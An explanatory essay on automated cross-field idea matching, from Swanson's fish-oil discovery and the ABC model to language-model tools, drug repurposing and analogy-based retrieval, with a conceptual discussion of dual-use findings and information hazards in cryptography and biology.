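# Automated matching of ideas across fields and the risk of dual-use discoveries

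## What idea matching is and when a discovery is dual-use

Automated idea matching uses computers to look for discoveries in existing knowledge. A program pairs a finding in one body of research with a gap in another, or a technique from one field with an unsolved problem in another, and someone then checks whether the pair leads to a discovery. The practice grew out of information science in the 1980s, and its early tools compared the titles of medical articles. Large language models, the AI systems that read and write text, can now match ideas across many fields and thousands of problems at a time.

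Most matches concern topics such as diet and migraine, or inequalities about networks, and are harmless. A few could help an attacker as much as a defender. The concern is greatest in cryptography, where a mathematical result can break the system that protects bank transfers, and in biology, where understanding a disease can help people cause it as well as cure it.

### Why useful links go unnoticed

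Researchers read little outside their own specialty, and even within it they fall behind. Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač (2025) point out in *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* that so many papers and preprints appear that scientists miss important findings or unknowingly repeat each other's work. Reading faster would not solve this, because part of the problem is how scientists divide up the work. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) explain in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* that when a specialty grows too big for its members to follow, it splits into subspecialties with their own literatures, each of a more or less manageable size. Science grows by adding specialties while the amount any one person reads stays about the same, so the connections between specialties tend to be neglected.

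Those relations multiply much faster than the papers do. A hundred specialties make 4,950 possible pairs and a thousand make 499,500, so ten times as many specialties means about a hundred times as many pairs to compare. Links that run through three or four fields add even more possibilities. Most pairs have no useful connection, but nobody can tell which ones do without comparing them.

There is some evidence that unusual combinations of ideas are fruitful. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites two analyses of citations. In one, covering 9.2 million papers, those that combined the least related areas of research received 72% more citations than average. In the other, covering 17.9 million, papers that added a few rarely combined areas to otherwise conventional prior work were nearly twice as likely to become highly cited. *Emerging approaches in literature-based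 discovery* (Sebastian, Siew and Orimaye, 2017) cites a study of US patents from 1790 to 2010, which found that many inventions were new combinations of existing techniques. But citations measure attention rather than truth, and every paper in the samples reports a combination that some researcher already found promising enough to write up. A program that pairs fields indiscriminately is therefore likely to find useful combinations much less often.

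### Undiscovered public knowledge

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, named the neglected links "undiscovered public knowledge." He argued that knowledge can be public and still undiscovered when people working independently have each published a piece of it and nobody has retrieved the pieces and put them together. In his first example, from medicine, some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Others, by different people, reported abnormally viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's disease, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers and toes. Swanson read both sets of papers and, without running an experiment, proposed that fish oil might help the patients. Two years later, medical researchers reported the first clinical trial in which it did.

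Two literatures can hide a discovery in this way only if they are complementary and isolated from each other. They are complementary if a reader of both could draw a conclusion that neither supports alone. Swanson and Smalheiser used citations to check for isolation, looking for pairs in which few or no papers in either literature cite the other and hardly any papers cite both. They acknowledged that this check shows only that nobody has published the link, and that whether someone has thought of it privately is a matter for conjecture.

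An unnoticed connection between two papers is only one form of such knowledge. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (Davies, 1989) also lists refutations that go unnoticed in other papers and weak pieces of evidence that become persuasive only when combined. An essay for the OECD by Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues describes an even simpler case, in which no living person has read an article in an obscure journal.

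Swanson also wrote that no one can ever verify that a search has retrieved everything relevant to a problem (quoted by Shutz in *Columbus and a Sea of Blue Ideas*, a university library's blog post). A researcher who finds no link has therefore not shown that there is none. By the same reasoning, nobody can certify that a published literature contains no dangerous combinations.

### Four ways of matching

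Computer systems go about this in several ways, which differ mainly in what a person has to supply and how finished the product is.

*Literature-based discovery* combines statements from separate papers to propose a link that no paper states. A system takes a collection of papers, usually with a starting topic such as a disease, and produces a ranked list of untested hypotheses. Most systems follow the ABC model, which holds that if A is linked to B in one literature and B to C in another, a link between A and C is worth testing. Smalheiser and colleagues observe that the number of such candidates is astronomical. Nearly all the difficulty is therefore in picking out the few that a scientist would consider worth pursuing.

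*Finding a technique from another field* starts with a description of an unsolved problem and produces a list of papers on other topics whose methods might carry over. Jung and colleagues look for a structural analogy, in which two problems have different parts but the same relations among those parts. They also require that the borrowed method would help, since the solution to one problem can be useless for another that closely resembles it.

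In *automated conjecturing*, a program produces mathematical statements that fit known examples but are not yet proved. *Automated Conjecturing with TxGraffiti* (Davila, 2024) describes TxGraffiti, a system that takes a table of mathematical objects and their numerical properties and produces inequalities that hold for the objects in the table. A mathematician still has to find out whether the inequalities hold for all other objects.

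In a *problem sweep*, one AI system works through a long list of open problems and produces attempted proofs, counterexamples and partial results of mixed quality. Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026), in *Bolzano*, ran their system on about 3,800 problems from mathematics and theoretical computer science and estimate that it solved about 200.

A researcher can use a hypothesis about a drug to decide where to look, whereas a correct proof may be ready to use. Sweeps also involve the least human attention per question. In the Bolzano experiments, a language model extracted the problems from papers, the system worked on them without individual guidance, and the team did not systematically review outputs that the software had not flagged as promising. This is a sensible way to spend scarce expert time, but it means that people may have a result for some time before anyone understands what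 it is.

### Dual-use findings and information hazards

The term "dual-use" comes from arms control. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* traces it in print to a 1993 discussion of products that have legitimate applications but are also used in weapons of mass destruction. In 2004, the US National Research Council still used it for civilian technology with military applications. Other writers define it by a technology's effects, regardless of whether the user is military. That sense suits discoveries better, since civilians can also misuse them, for example to forge a bank's digital signature. A dual-use discovery is therefore one that can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes.

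Taken literally, "dual-use" covers almost everything. A street map, for example, helps both ambulance drivers and burglars. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas, 2014) gives a narrower account, in which a problem arises only when someone is considering a project that is likely to create or spread scientific knowledge, the knowledge has both good and bad uses, and the risk of bad use is high enough to make it unclear whether the person may permissibly go ahead. In the life sciences, the World Health Organization uses "dual-use research of concern" to mean research that scientists intend for benefit but that others might misapply to do harm.

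Both accounts fit idea matching a little awkwardly, because both seem to assume a researcher with a particular piece of work in mind. Someone who launches a search over thousands of problems has thought about the search as a whole but not about each possible answer, and may not be able to recognise a dangerous one. Zámečník and colleagues, for example, say that their expertise did not cover all the fields involved. Douglas's question of whether to go ahead may therefore come up only once the knowledge exists, when the practical question is who should learn of it.

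In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from the spread of true information. The definition excludes false information, such as a mistaken report that someone has broken a cipher, which might cause panic but wouldn't help anyone read a message. Bostrom separates several ways in which true information can do harm. A *data hazard* lies in specific details, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An *idea hazard* can come from a general idea alone. A capable engineer who knows that a fission reaction could make a bomb may need only effort to work out the rest, and it helps to learn that someone else has succeeded. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing at something that is already public. There are countless ways to do damage, so singling out the most potent ones shortens the search for someone who wants to do harm.

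Idea matching can create an attention hazard even when it links two published papers. An attacker could have read both, but would first have had to find that pair among millions, and the software does that work. For the same reason, Bostrom rejects the view that further discussion of a public idea is always harmless. He also warns that clumsy attempts at suppression can backfire, because an adversary who notices the secrecy may conclude that the idea is valuable. His paper provides terms for discussing such harms but does not settle questions of policy, and it expressly leaves aside how common the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of open information.

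An innocent request can produce a dangerous answer. When a user asks for help hurting someone, a company that checks what people type has at least a chance of noticing. But a mathematician might ask, out of curiosity, for a quicker way to calculate some quantity in number theory and receive a method that also speeds up an attack on a cipher. A reviewer would have no grounds to stop the question, and the mathematician may not notice anything odd about the answer. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* describes an older version of this problem, in which researchers see a breakthrough and mean no harm, and the trouble starts when other people put the knowledge to a different use.

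The two cases overlap somewhat, since a user with bad intentions can word a request innocently. But dangerous answers would still be a problem even if every user were honest, and they are the main worry in idea matching, where people search because they do not know what they will find.

### Why a theorem can weaken a cipher

The example of the mathematician depends on an unusual feature of public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers exchange secrets over the internet. With an older kind of cipher, sender and receiver share one secret key, which they must first exchange safely. Public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys. The receiver publishes one, and anyone can lock a message with it. Only the other key, which the receiver keeps private, can unlock the message. Digital signatures work in a similar way. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the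 public one. Academic researchers published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. British government cryptographers had worked it out several years earlier but kept it secret until 1997, which illustrates Swanson and Smalheiser's caution about what people may know privately.

The two keys must be mathematically related so that one can undo the work of the other. In principle, then, anybody could calculate the private key from the public one. But this would mean reversing a calculation that is easy to do and, as far as is publicly known, far too slow to reverse in practice. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 takes a few seconds with a pencil. Finding the two factors of 3,233 takes longer, and the gap becomes immense as the numbers grow. RSA, a widely used system that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977, relies on this gap. The number in an RSA public key is commonly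 617 digits long.

Factoring is "hard" here only in the sense that able people have looked for a fast method for decades without publishing one. Cryptographers have no proof that such a method is impossible, so the security of such a cipher is partly a bet that mathematicians will fail to discover one. If someone proves that there is a short cut, or shows how to turn the problem into a different one that has a short cut, every system that relies on the problem becomes weaker at once, even if nobody steals a key or finds a mistake in the software. An eavesdropper who stored encrypted messages years ago can also read them once the short cut becomes practical.

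This happened in theory in 1994, when the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, a machine that calculates with the quantum states of physical systems, could factor numbers quickly. No such machine existed, so RSA continued to protect people's messages, but cryptographers had to start looking for post-quantum cryptography, which would resist attack by quantum computers. Much of it relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic published new results on these problems from an AI model.

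Some theorems about a cipher give its users better grounds to trust it, because they show that breaking it would be at least as hard as solving a problem that experts already believe to be hard. Others describe an asymptotic attack, which beats the known attacks once keys are large enough, but that size may be far larger than any in use. Judging the practical danger requires working out how much computation the attack needs at the key sizes people use.

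In biology, a match between two papers is only a hypothesis. Someone with skill, materials and a laboratory has to test it and make something physical from it before it can heal or harm anyone. A practical method for breaking a cipher, by contrast, needs only a computer, and sometimes an ordinary one is enough.

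## Finding hidden links in published papers

Literature-based discovery is the oldest form of idea matching, and nearly all of it is in medicine. Medical abstracts are free to download in bulk, and many medical questions are about whether one named thing affects another, which a program can at least look for in text.

### The ABC model step by step

Suppose a researcher is looking for new treatments for migraine. In the simplest version of the ABC model, a program collects all the papers with "migraine" in the title or abstract and counts which other terms occur in them unusually often. It throws out words like "patient" that are too general to be useful. The remaining terms, called B terms, might include a brain chemical or a property of blood vessels. The program then runs the search again with each B term in place of "migraine" and collects the terms that occur with it, called C terms.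 It removes any C terms that already appear alongside migraine in published papers, because those links are not hidden. It ranks the rest, for instance by how many different B terms lead to them.

This is *open discovery*, in which the user supplies only A. In *closed discovery*, the user supplies both ends, such as migraine and magnesium, and the program looks for B terms that might explain a connection. Closed discovery helps people who already have a hunch to test. Open discovery needs no hunch, but it produces far more candidates. If migraine leads to 200 B terms and each of those leads to 200 C terms, there are 40,000 routes. Closed discovery can also produce an unmanageable number of routes. *A Hybrid Approach to Literature-Based Discovery* (Preiss, 2025) cites a search that found 2,740,314 paths between 35 compounds from Xanthium plants and three types of diabetes.

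A path is also weak evidence, because two terms can appear together when one causes the other, one prevents the other, or someone checked and found no connection. If a disease thickens the blood, a drug that thins it might help and a drug that thickens it would probably make things worse, but a program that only counts words will propose both. The method therefore finds harmful links as readily as helpful ones, and in 2001 Swanson used it to look for viruses that someone might develop into weapons.

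### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

When Swanson worked on his first case in 1986, there were about 2,000 papers on Raynaud's disease and about 1,000 on dietary fish oil. Comparing each paper in one group with each in the other would have taken two million comparisons. The job was manageable because a few blood properties came up in both groups. Besides thick blood, the Raynaud's papers reported platelets (the cell fragments that form clots) that clumped together too easily and blood vessels that narrowed too much. The fish oil papers reported that the oil shifted these properties in the opposite direction.

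Swanson and Smalheiser later turned the procedure into a program called Arrowsmith, which they demonstrated on the same case in 1997. As Sebastian and colleagues describe it, the search started from the other end, with fish oil. The program retrieved every article with "fish oil" in the title, picked out terms that occurred with it relatively often, such as "blood viscosity", and searched on each of them. The resulting list of possible targets included Raynaud's.

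In the clinical trial, which DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published in 1989, 32 patients took either fish oil or an olive oil placebo for 12 weeks, and the researchers tested how their fingers responded to cold. Fish oil delayed the attacks in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying cause, but did not help those whose Raynaud's came from another disease. The trial therefore supported Swanson's prediction for some patients, though it was too small to settle the matter.

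There is also some doubt about how far the literature led Swanson to the idea. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, an essay on the history of the field, points out that he had Raynaud's and often suffered from migraines, the subject of his second discovery. He later proposed that endurance athletes might be at greater risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and he was a keen runner who had that too. This doesn't make the hypotheses less likely to be true, but it means Swanson had an unusually good reason to care about the starting terms he chose, and a program working through a medical dictionary lacks that guidance.

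### Relations, graphs and word embeddings

Later systems try to capture how two terms are related, as well as whether they occur together. SemRep, a widely used tool, applies rules to a sentence and produces triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "fish oil – treats – Raynaud's disease". A program that works with triples can ignore pairs of terms that merely appear on the same page. But Preiss cites an evaluation in which 55% of SemRep's triples were correct and it found only 34% of those it should have found.

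Millions of triples together form a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are things such as drugs, genes and diseases, and whose edges are the relations between them. A hidden link is an edge that should be in the graph but is missing. Kastrin and colleagues describe two ways to look for missing edges, a task known as link prediction. A program can score how plausible a complete triple is, or it can take two parts of a triple, such as a drug and "treats", and predict the third. Either way, it learns from the edges already in the graph. If drugs that treat arthritis tend to act on certain proteins, and a drug for something else acts on the same proteins, the missing edge between that drug and arthritis will get a high score. The program can weigh many paths between a drug and a disease at once, whereas the original ABC model follows them one at a time. But it is often hard to tell why a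 pair scored well, which a doctor will want to know when deciding whether to pursue it.

Methods based on word embeddings don't need triples. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* discusses an example from Tshitoyan and colleagues (2019), who ran an algorithm over 3.3 million materials science abstracts. The algorithm gave each of about 500,000 words a list of 200 numbers, called its embedding. Words that appear near similar words get similar embeddings. The researchers then ranked chemical formulas by how close their embeddings were to that of "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. Many of the top-ranked materials were well-known thermoelectrics, but some had probably never been reported as thermoelectric.

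This is less of a departure from Swanson than it looks. The algorithm approximates an enormous table of *pointwise mutual information*, which for two words x and y is

log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

Here P(x, y) is the probability of finding the two words close together, and P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities of finding each one at all. If each word turns up in 1% of passages, they would occur together by chance in 0.01%. If they occur together in 0.1%, the ratio inside the brackets is 10, and the pair gets a high value. Embeddings are therefore still based on counting which words occur together. A formula can end up close to "thermoelectric" even if the two never occur together, because they share neighbouring words, which still serve as B terms.

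### Language models as readers and judges

Preiss notes that language models asked directly for hidden links tend to repeat well-established information. She therefore kept the ABC model for proposing links and used language models to extract triples from abstracts and remove candidates that were already common knowledge.

For the first job, the language model Command R+ received ten abstracts with their triples as examples and then extracted triples from new abstracts. Preiss ran the same ABC search on these triples and on SemRep's, using papers from fixed periods before four known discoveries. Both sets led to all four discoveries, but the language model's set produced fewer candidates.

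| Known discovery | Candidates using SemRep | Candidates using the language model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fish oil and Raynaud's disease | 99 | 33 |
| Magnesium and migraine | 3,693 | 1,400 |
| Thalidomide and myasthenia gravis | 3,829 | 3,590 |
| Indomethacin and Alzheimer's disease | 151,241 | 85,412 |

A specialist could read a list of 33 candidates in an afternoon, but not a list of 85,412. People most need help with big literatures, like the one on Alzheimer's. Preiss counted the candidates without ranking them, so "finding" indomethacin means only that it was somewhere on the list.

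Fewer than 1% of the triples that the two methods extracted from the same abstracts matched exactly, partly because the language model tended to use more specific terms, such as "allergic histamine release" where SemRep had "Histamine Release". What a system can discover evidently depends a good deal on how it extracts the facts.

For the second job, Preiss used a model to check whether each of 1,000 candidates from each method, drawn from more recent papers, was already known. It classified 28% of SemRep's candidates and 19% of the language model's as known, sometimes without good reason. For example, it classified the link between anticonvulsants and diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, as known, but its explanation gave only grounds for investigating the link. The method is supposed to find plausible links that nobody has investigated, and a filter like this could discard them.

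*SKiM-GPT* (Freeman, Millikin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model at a later stage, to judge whether the literature supports a candidate. The user supplies lists of A, B and C terms, for example Alzheimer's disease, about 19,000 human genes and all the drugs approved in the United States. The program searches PubMed, the main database of medical papers, for abstracts that mention an A with a B or a B with a C. It applies Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that a pair would occur together so often by chance. A small language model then discards irrelevant abstracts, which turn up because medical abbreviations are ambiguous. "AHR", for example, can mean a gene or the statistic "adjusted hazard ratio". Finally, a large model reads the remaining abstracts and scores a hypothesis of the form "drug C treats disease A through its effect on gene B" from −2 (strongly refuted)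 to +2 (strongly supported). The user also gets the model's reasons and the abstracts.

To check the scores, four biologists read the same abstracts for 14 hypotheses and gave their own scores. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reading 159 abstracts took each biologist 8.42 hours on average, at an estimated cost of $336.80. The system took 0.23 hours and cost $8.62. The savings are large, but the check covered only 14 hypotheses, all four biologists co-wrote the paper, and two of them had chosen the hypotheses.

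Freeman and colleagues also tested the system on the 20 strongest links that the search found for breast cancer. It classified 19 correctly, accepting 16 and rejecting three false leads. Most of the 16 involve drugs that cancer doctors know well, so the test measures how accurately the system interprets the literature, not whether it can find anything new.

A model might also base its scores on its training data and ignore the abstracts. With no abstracts, it gave established breast cancer drugs a median score of +2 for helping patients, so it had learned about them in training. But when Freeman and colleagues supplied invented abstracts in which the drugs did not work, the scores followed the abstracts. This suggests that the model does use the abstracts it is given, but a fraudulent paper would presumably sway the scores too. The tool is free to anyone with an email address, and according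 to the Morgridge Institute for Research's *Welcome to the SKiM Suite*, it now searches more than 40 million abstracts.

### Every drug against every disease

Drug repurposing, or finding new uses for existing drugs, is the clearest case of trying every possible match. The lists of drugs and diseases are both finite, and the drugs have already passed safety tests, which saves six or seven years of early research by one estimate that Preiss cites.

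The most ambitious attempt is by Every Cure, a nonprofit in Philadelphia that the physician David Fajgenbaum co-founded in 2022. Repurposing projects usually start from one disease or, less often, one drug, but Every Cure aims to score every drug against every disease. In July 2026, 6abc's *Overheard with Ajay Raju featuring Dr. David Fajgenbaum* (2026) gave the totals as 4,000 drugs, 18,000 diseases and 75 million possible combinations. Every Cure's technical documentation, *Matrix Project*, gives about 60 million scored pairs. The gap may reflect different dates or ways of listing diseases. Every Cure uses link prediction to produce the scores. It combines several sources into a knowledge graph, trains models on the known "treats" edges, and applies them to all other pairs of drugs and diseases.

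People then have to look at the results, and they can get to only a small fraction of them. According to Every Cure's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the staff had assessed about 8,000 of the 75 million possible pairs. They carried out 99 medical reviews and 16 deeper ones, a scientific council endorsed 11 candidates, and nine became active programs. The medical team goes through more than 1,000 candidates a month. At 1,000 a month, it would need about 6,000 years to look at all 75 million, so Every Cure's staff will almost certainly never consider a pair with a low score.

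The scoring's contribution so far is hard to judge because some ideas in the pipeline came from AI predictions and others from experts, and the published totals do not separate them. The nine programs include both laboratory studies of whether lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, can stop cancer returning after surgery and efforts to educate doctors about treatments that others had already studied.

The patients whose recoveries feature in the annual report came to Fajgenbaum when their doctors had run out of options. Their recoveries came from his own searches and laboratory work, but one is still an example of ABC reasoning. In 2016 his uncle Michael had angiosarcoma, a rare cancer of the blood vessels, and doctors had given him three months to live. Fajgenbaum found a neglected 2013 paper that reported high levels of a protein called PD-L1 in several angiosarcoma patients. Pembrolizumab, a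 drug for other cancers, was already known to act on the same pathway. Michael's tumour also had high PD-L1, and he took the drug. He was still free of cancer nine years later, and US cancer guidelines now recommend pembrolizumab for angiosarcoma.

The arthritis drug adalimumab comes closer to a success for the scoring itself. The Pennsylvania Gazette reported that it ranked first for Castleman disease, a rare immune disorder, in a pilot run, and that a patient who received it was still doing well two years later. That recovery is encouraging, but one case can't show how often the top-ranked drug would work.

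The best-known success is BenevolentAI's search for a COVID-19 treatment, which Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025) recounts. In January 2020, researchers at the drug discovery company used knowledge graphs drawn from the literature to cut 378 candidates to six within two days. They settled on baricitinib, which doctors already prescribed for rheumatoid arthritis. They hoped it would calm inflammation and also keep the virus out of cells by blocking AAK1, a protein that helps control what enters them. The US Food and Drug Administration authorized it for emergency use in November 2020.

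Elicit, which makes AI tools for researchers, calls the benefit large, but the trials suggest it is more modest. In ACTT-2, the 1,033-patient trial that supported the authorization, median recovery time fell from eight days to seven. The much larger RECOVERY trial later found that baricitinib reduced deaths within 28 days from 14% to 12%, which would still save many lives in a pandemic. Neither trial shows whether blocking AAK1 contributed. The drug may have helped only by calming inflammation, so a match may be useful even if only half of the reasoning behind it is right.

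### Testing a system on later papers

Clinical trials are too slow for comparing programs, so researchers mostly rely on shortcuts. The oldest is to test whether a new program can repeat Swanson's discoveries. There are few of these to repeat, and researchers already know the answers, which can influence how they run the test. Sebastian and colleagues describe an attempt to repeat the magnesium discovery in which researchers removed several highly ranked B terms because they knew those terms would not lead to magnesium. Someone searching for an unknown link would not have known which terms to remove.

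The main alternative is *time-sliced evaluation*. The researcher picks a cut-off date, gives the program only papers from before it, and counts how many of the proposed links appear in later papers. Tshitoyan and colleagues did this with their thermoelectric rankings for each year from 2001 to 2018. On average, a top-50 material was eight times as likely as a randomly chosen one to be studied as a thermoelectric within five years. But most materials are obviously unsuitable, and the advantage fell to three times when the comparison included only materials whose electronic structure made the property possible, according to *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*. The smaller advantage is still useful, but the drop shows how much better a system can look when it is compared with a weak baseline.

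Preiss ran a smaller test, generating candidates from papers published in January and February 2023 and looking for them in papers from March 2023 to December 2024. Of the 124,086 candidates from the language model's triples, 0.45% later appeared as treatments, against 0.32% of the 207,123 from SemRep's. A reader would therefore waste less time on the language model's list. But these percentages amount to roughly 560 links for the language model and 660 for SemRep, so the older tool found more. The better choice depends on whether someone is available to read the extra 83,000 candidates.

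These percentages are so low partly because of how the test works. It counts a true link as a mistake if nobody published it within two years of the cut-off, which is a short time in medicine. Worse, the method is supposed to find connections that specialists overlook, and those are the least likely to be published soon after the cut-off. A program could score well by predicting what researchers were about to try anyway.

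The test can also reward trivial predictions if a program gets a point whenever two terms start to appear together. Elicit gives the example of diabetes and blood sugar. Preiss avoided this by requiring a "treats" relation, but relied on SemRep to recognise one, so any treatment that SemRep missed counted as a failure.

Language models add a further problem because their training data may include the later papers. The version of Command R+ that Preiss used had a knowledge cut-off of October 2023, seven months into the test period. Preiss used it only to extract triples from older abstracts, which should limit the problem, but a model asked to *propose* links could reproduce them from its training data. Elicit says that there is no reliable way to remove knowledge from a trained model, and that training a new one for each cut-off date would cost more than academic researchers can afford. Tyagin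 and Safro (2024) still list evaluation among the major problems of systems that generate hypotheses.

### Why so few discoveries have followed

After nearly forty years, the field's leading example is still fish oil. Elicit calls literature-based discovery on its own "mostly a theoretical undertaking" and finds that few results have led to clinical trials or approved drugs. Working scientists, whom the field set out to help, have made little use of its tools.

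Defenders can point to a longer list from Sebastian and colleagues, who cite proposed links between oestrogen and Alzheimer's disease, between Parkinson's and Crohn's disease, and between curcumin, from turmeric, and diseases of the retina, along with possible treatments for cataracts and multiple sclerosis. But a link can be on this list without anyone having confirmed it in patients. Many of the entries come from people demonstrating their own software, and a hypothesis that only its author believes does little to answer the objection.

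It may also be too early to judge systems built on language models, since a good hypothesis from 2024 could easily still be untested in the laboratory. In October 2025, Elicit mentioned Google's AI co-scientist, which had proposed a mechanism that a research group had already confirmed but not yet published. The models have improved a good deal since then.

Another explanation is that papers leave out much of what scientists know, including skills learned at the bench and many failed experiments. Better search methods cannot find information that the literature does not contain. Freeman and colleagues warn that missing negative results could also make their scores too favourable, especially when there are few abstracts on a topic.

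The strongest reply is that many good matches could be untested for lack of money. Testing a hypothesis is expensive, even though producing one costs almost nothing, and for an old drug there may be nobody who would profit from the answer. Every Cure says that 80% of approved drugs are off-patent and unprofitable. The doctor who treated the Castleman patient told The Pennsylvania Gazette that a trial of adalimumab would cost tens of millions of dollars, for a use that would probably involve fewer than 100 patients a year in North America.

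A government grant should give some idea of whether a shortage of clinical trials explains the shortage of discoveries. In February 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly-based Every Cure gets $76M in funding from ARPA-H* (2026) reported that the US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health would pay for laboratory studies of at least 20 repurposed drugs over three years and clinical trials of another 10. If most of the drugs fail, that explanation will be less plausible. The cost of trials already looks like an incomplete explanation, because new materials don't need clinical trials, and Elicit finds that discoveries of new materials from the current literature are lacking too.

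## Matching a problem to a technique from another field

The ABC model works only if some B term appears in both literatures, so it misses links between papers that share no terminology. *Same Problem, Different Field* (Kulikowski, 2026) gives the example of estimating something that changes over time, such as a spacecraft's position, from a series of imperfect measurements. Control engineers do this with a "Kalman filter", which pharmacologists call "Bayesian forecasting" and geoscientists call "data assimilation". Another calculation scores each member of a network by the scores of the members linked to it. It is called "PageRank" when it ranks web pages and "Eigenfactor" when it ranks academic journals, and sports analysts use it to rank teams.

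When researchers miss these overlaps, one field may rely on a one-off script or pay for a closed program while another has free, well-tested software for the same calculation. Spotting them can also improve the science. Epidemiologists have borrowed forecasting methods from meteorologists, and researchers who model crime have borrowed from seismologists who study aftershocks.

Keyword search is little help because the searcher must know the other field's name for the technique, and anyone who knows it has already done most of the searching. Jung and colleagues tried a standard keyword method, BM25, on a question about how to map the links between stress at work and job satisfaction without including unnecessary ones. The right answer was a statistics paper about Gaussian graphical models, which has almost no words in common with the question. BM25 ranked it 148th out of 151.

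Tools that compare papers by topic have a different weakness. Many of them learn from citations, so they place a paper close to the ones it cites. Because researchers mostly cite their own field, the tools learn to place papers from different fields far apart.

### Analogy as a match between relations

To match ideas that share neither words nor topics, most of this research relies on a theory by the psychologist Dedre Gentner, who argued in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) that an analogy is a match between relations. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else, even though one is a small metal cylinder and the other is a lake.

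The theory separates attributes, which describe one thing ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which connect two or more things ("the planet revolves around the sun"). To interpret "the atom is like the solar system", a person pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets. The person drops attributes such as the sun's yellow color and carries over the relations, inferring that the nucleus attracts the electrons and that the electrons revolve around it.

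Some relations don't carry over. The sun is heavier and hotter than the planets, but only "heavier" applies to the atom's nucleus and electrons. Gentner explains this with the *systematicity principle*, which holds that people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, distance, attraction and motion all depend on one another, whereas the sun's temperature has nothing to do with why the planets orbit it.

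An analogy only suggests conclusions, and they can be wrong. In the 1920s, for instance, physicists gave up the picture of electrons as tiny planets. People are also bad at finding analogies. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an experiment in which participants had to argue a case about a situation with the same structure as a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% of them used the film in their argument when the situation also resembled it on the surface, but only 30% did when the resemblance was purely structural. Experts get better at seeing past the surface within their own field, but that is less useful when the technique they need comes from another field.

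### A definition for research papers

Jung and colleagues turn the theory into a test that a language model can apply to two papers. They treat a research problem *q* as a set of objects, O_q, and a set of relations among those objects, R_q. The other paper, *d*, has its own sets, O_d and R_d. A mapping M pairs objects in *q* with counterparts in *d*, and the relations that the two problems share are

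S = { r(o₁, …, oₖ) in R_q such that r(M(o₁), …, M(oₖ)) is in R_d }

S contains every relation from the first problem that still holds in the second after M swaps each object for its counterpart. The papers are analogous if M pairs at least two objects and S contains at least one relation. The two papers must also share no topic, and the second paper's contribution must help solve the first paper's problem.

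Their main example is the origin of diffusion models, the technique behind many AI image generators. The problem was to produce new images that resemble those in a collection. Such images follow a distribution, meaning that some arrangements of pixels are far more likely than others, and this distribution is too complicated to sample from directly. In 2015, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues instead added a little noise to the images repeatedly, until only noise was left, and trained a neural network to reverse each step. Pure noise is easy to generate, so the network could start from noise and work backwards to a new image.

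The idea came from nonequilibrium physics. The papers they cited include a 1997 paper by Christopher Jarzynski about driving a physical system from one equilibrium state to another. M pairs the distribution of images with the initial state and the distribution of noise with the final state. S contains only the relation "converts", since in both cases a process converts the first into the second. A well-known 2014 paper is also about generating images, but it uses a different method that doesn't transfer to the problem.

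The definition sets a low bar, requiring a match of only two objects and one relation. Baking converts dough into bread and an image generator converts its input into an image, but nobody would study baking to build an image generator. Gentner's systematicity principle would count against a match based on a single relation, but the formal definition has no equivalent. Ruling out poor matches therefore depends almost entirely on the requirement that the borrowed idea be useful, which is also the hardest part of the definition to check automatically.

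### Mining past transfers from citations

To build a test, Jung and colleagues looked for transfers that researchers had already made. They sampled papers from 2010 to 2025, with equal numbers from 26 fields, and used a classification of about 4,500 topics to pick out cited papers that shared no topic with the paper citing them. A language model tried to extract an analogy from the titles, the abstracts and the sentences containing the citation. It discarded about 91% of the pairs, mostly because the citation only provided background. A second model checked that the citing researchers had used the cited work. A third turned each problem into a question of about 20 words that didn't hint at the solution, and rated how useful the cited paper would be for answering it.

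The finished test has 1,300 questions, 50 from each field, and 151 candidate papers for each question. The right answer is the paper that the researchers drew on. The other 150 candidates look relevant, but a model rated them as unhelpful. Fifty of them share a topic with the paper behind the question, 50 share a topic only with the right answer, and 50 share a topic with neither. One author checked samples of the models' judgements and agreed with 92% to 96% of them.

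Most of the transfers shown in the paper are more modest than diffusion models. In one, researchers studying cotton flowers borrowed a method of collecting gene sequences from a project on tilapia. In another, a study of how people respond to death in Disney films drew on research into how children cope with stress. Four in five of the transfers cross from one field to another, and just under half cross a wider boundary, such as the one between the health sciences and the social sciences.

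### How well programs find the right paper

Ranking the candidates at random would put the right paper in the top ten 6.6% of the time (10 in 151). Jung and colleagues tested eleven retrievers, programs that search large collections quickly, and a language model that reranks a short list.

| Method | Right paper in top ten | Right paper first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random order | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| SPECTER2, a retriever trained on scientific papers | 9% | 2% |
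| BM25 keyword search | 16% | 4% |
| Gemini Embedding, a general-purpose retriever | 26% | 10% |
| Best retriever after extra training on transfers | 70% | 43% |
| Language-model reranker | 81% | 58% |

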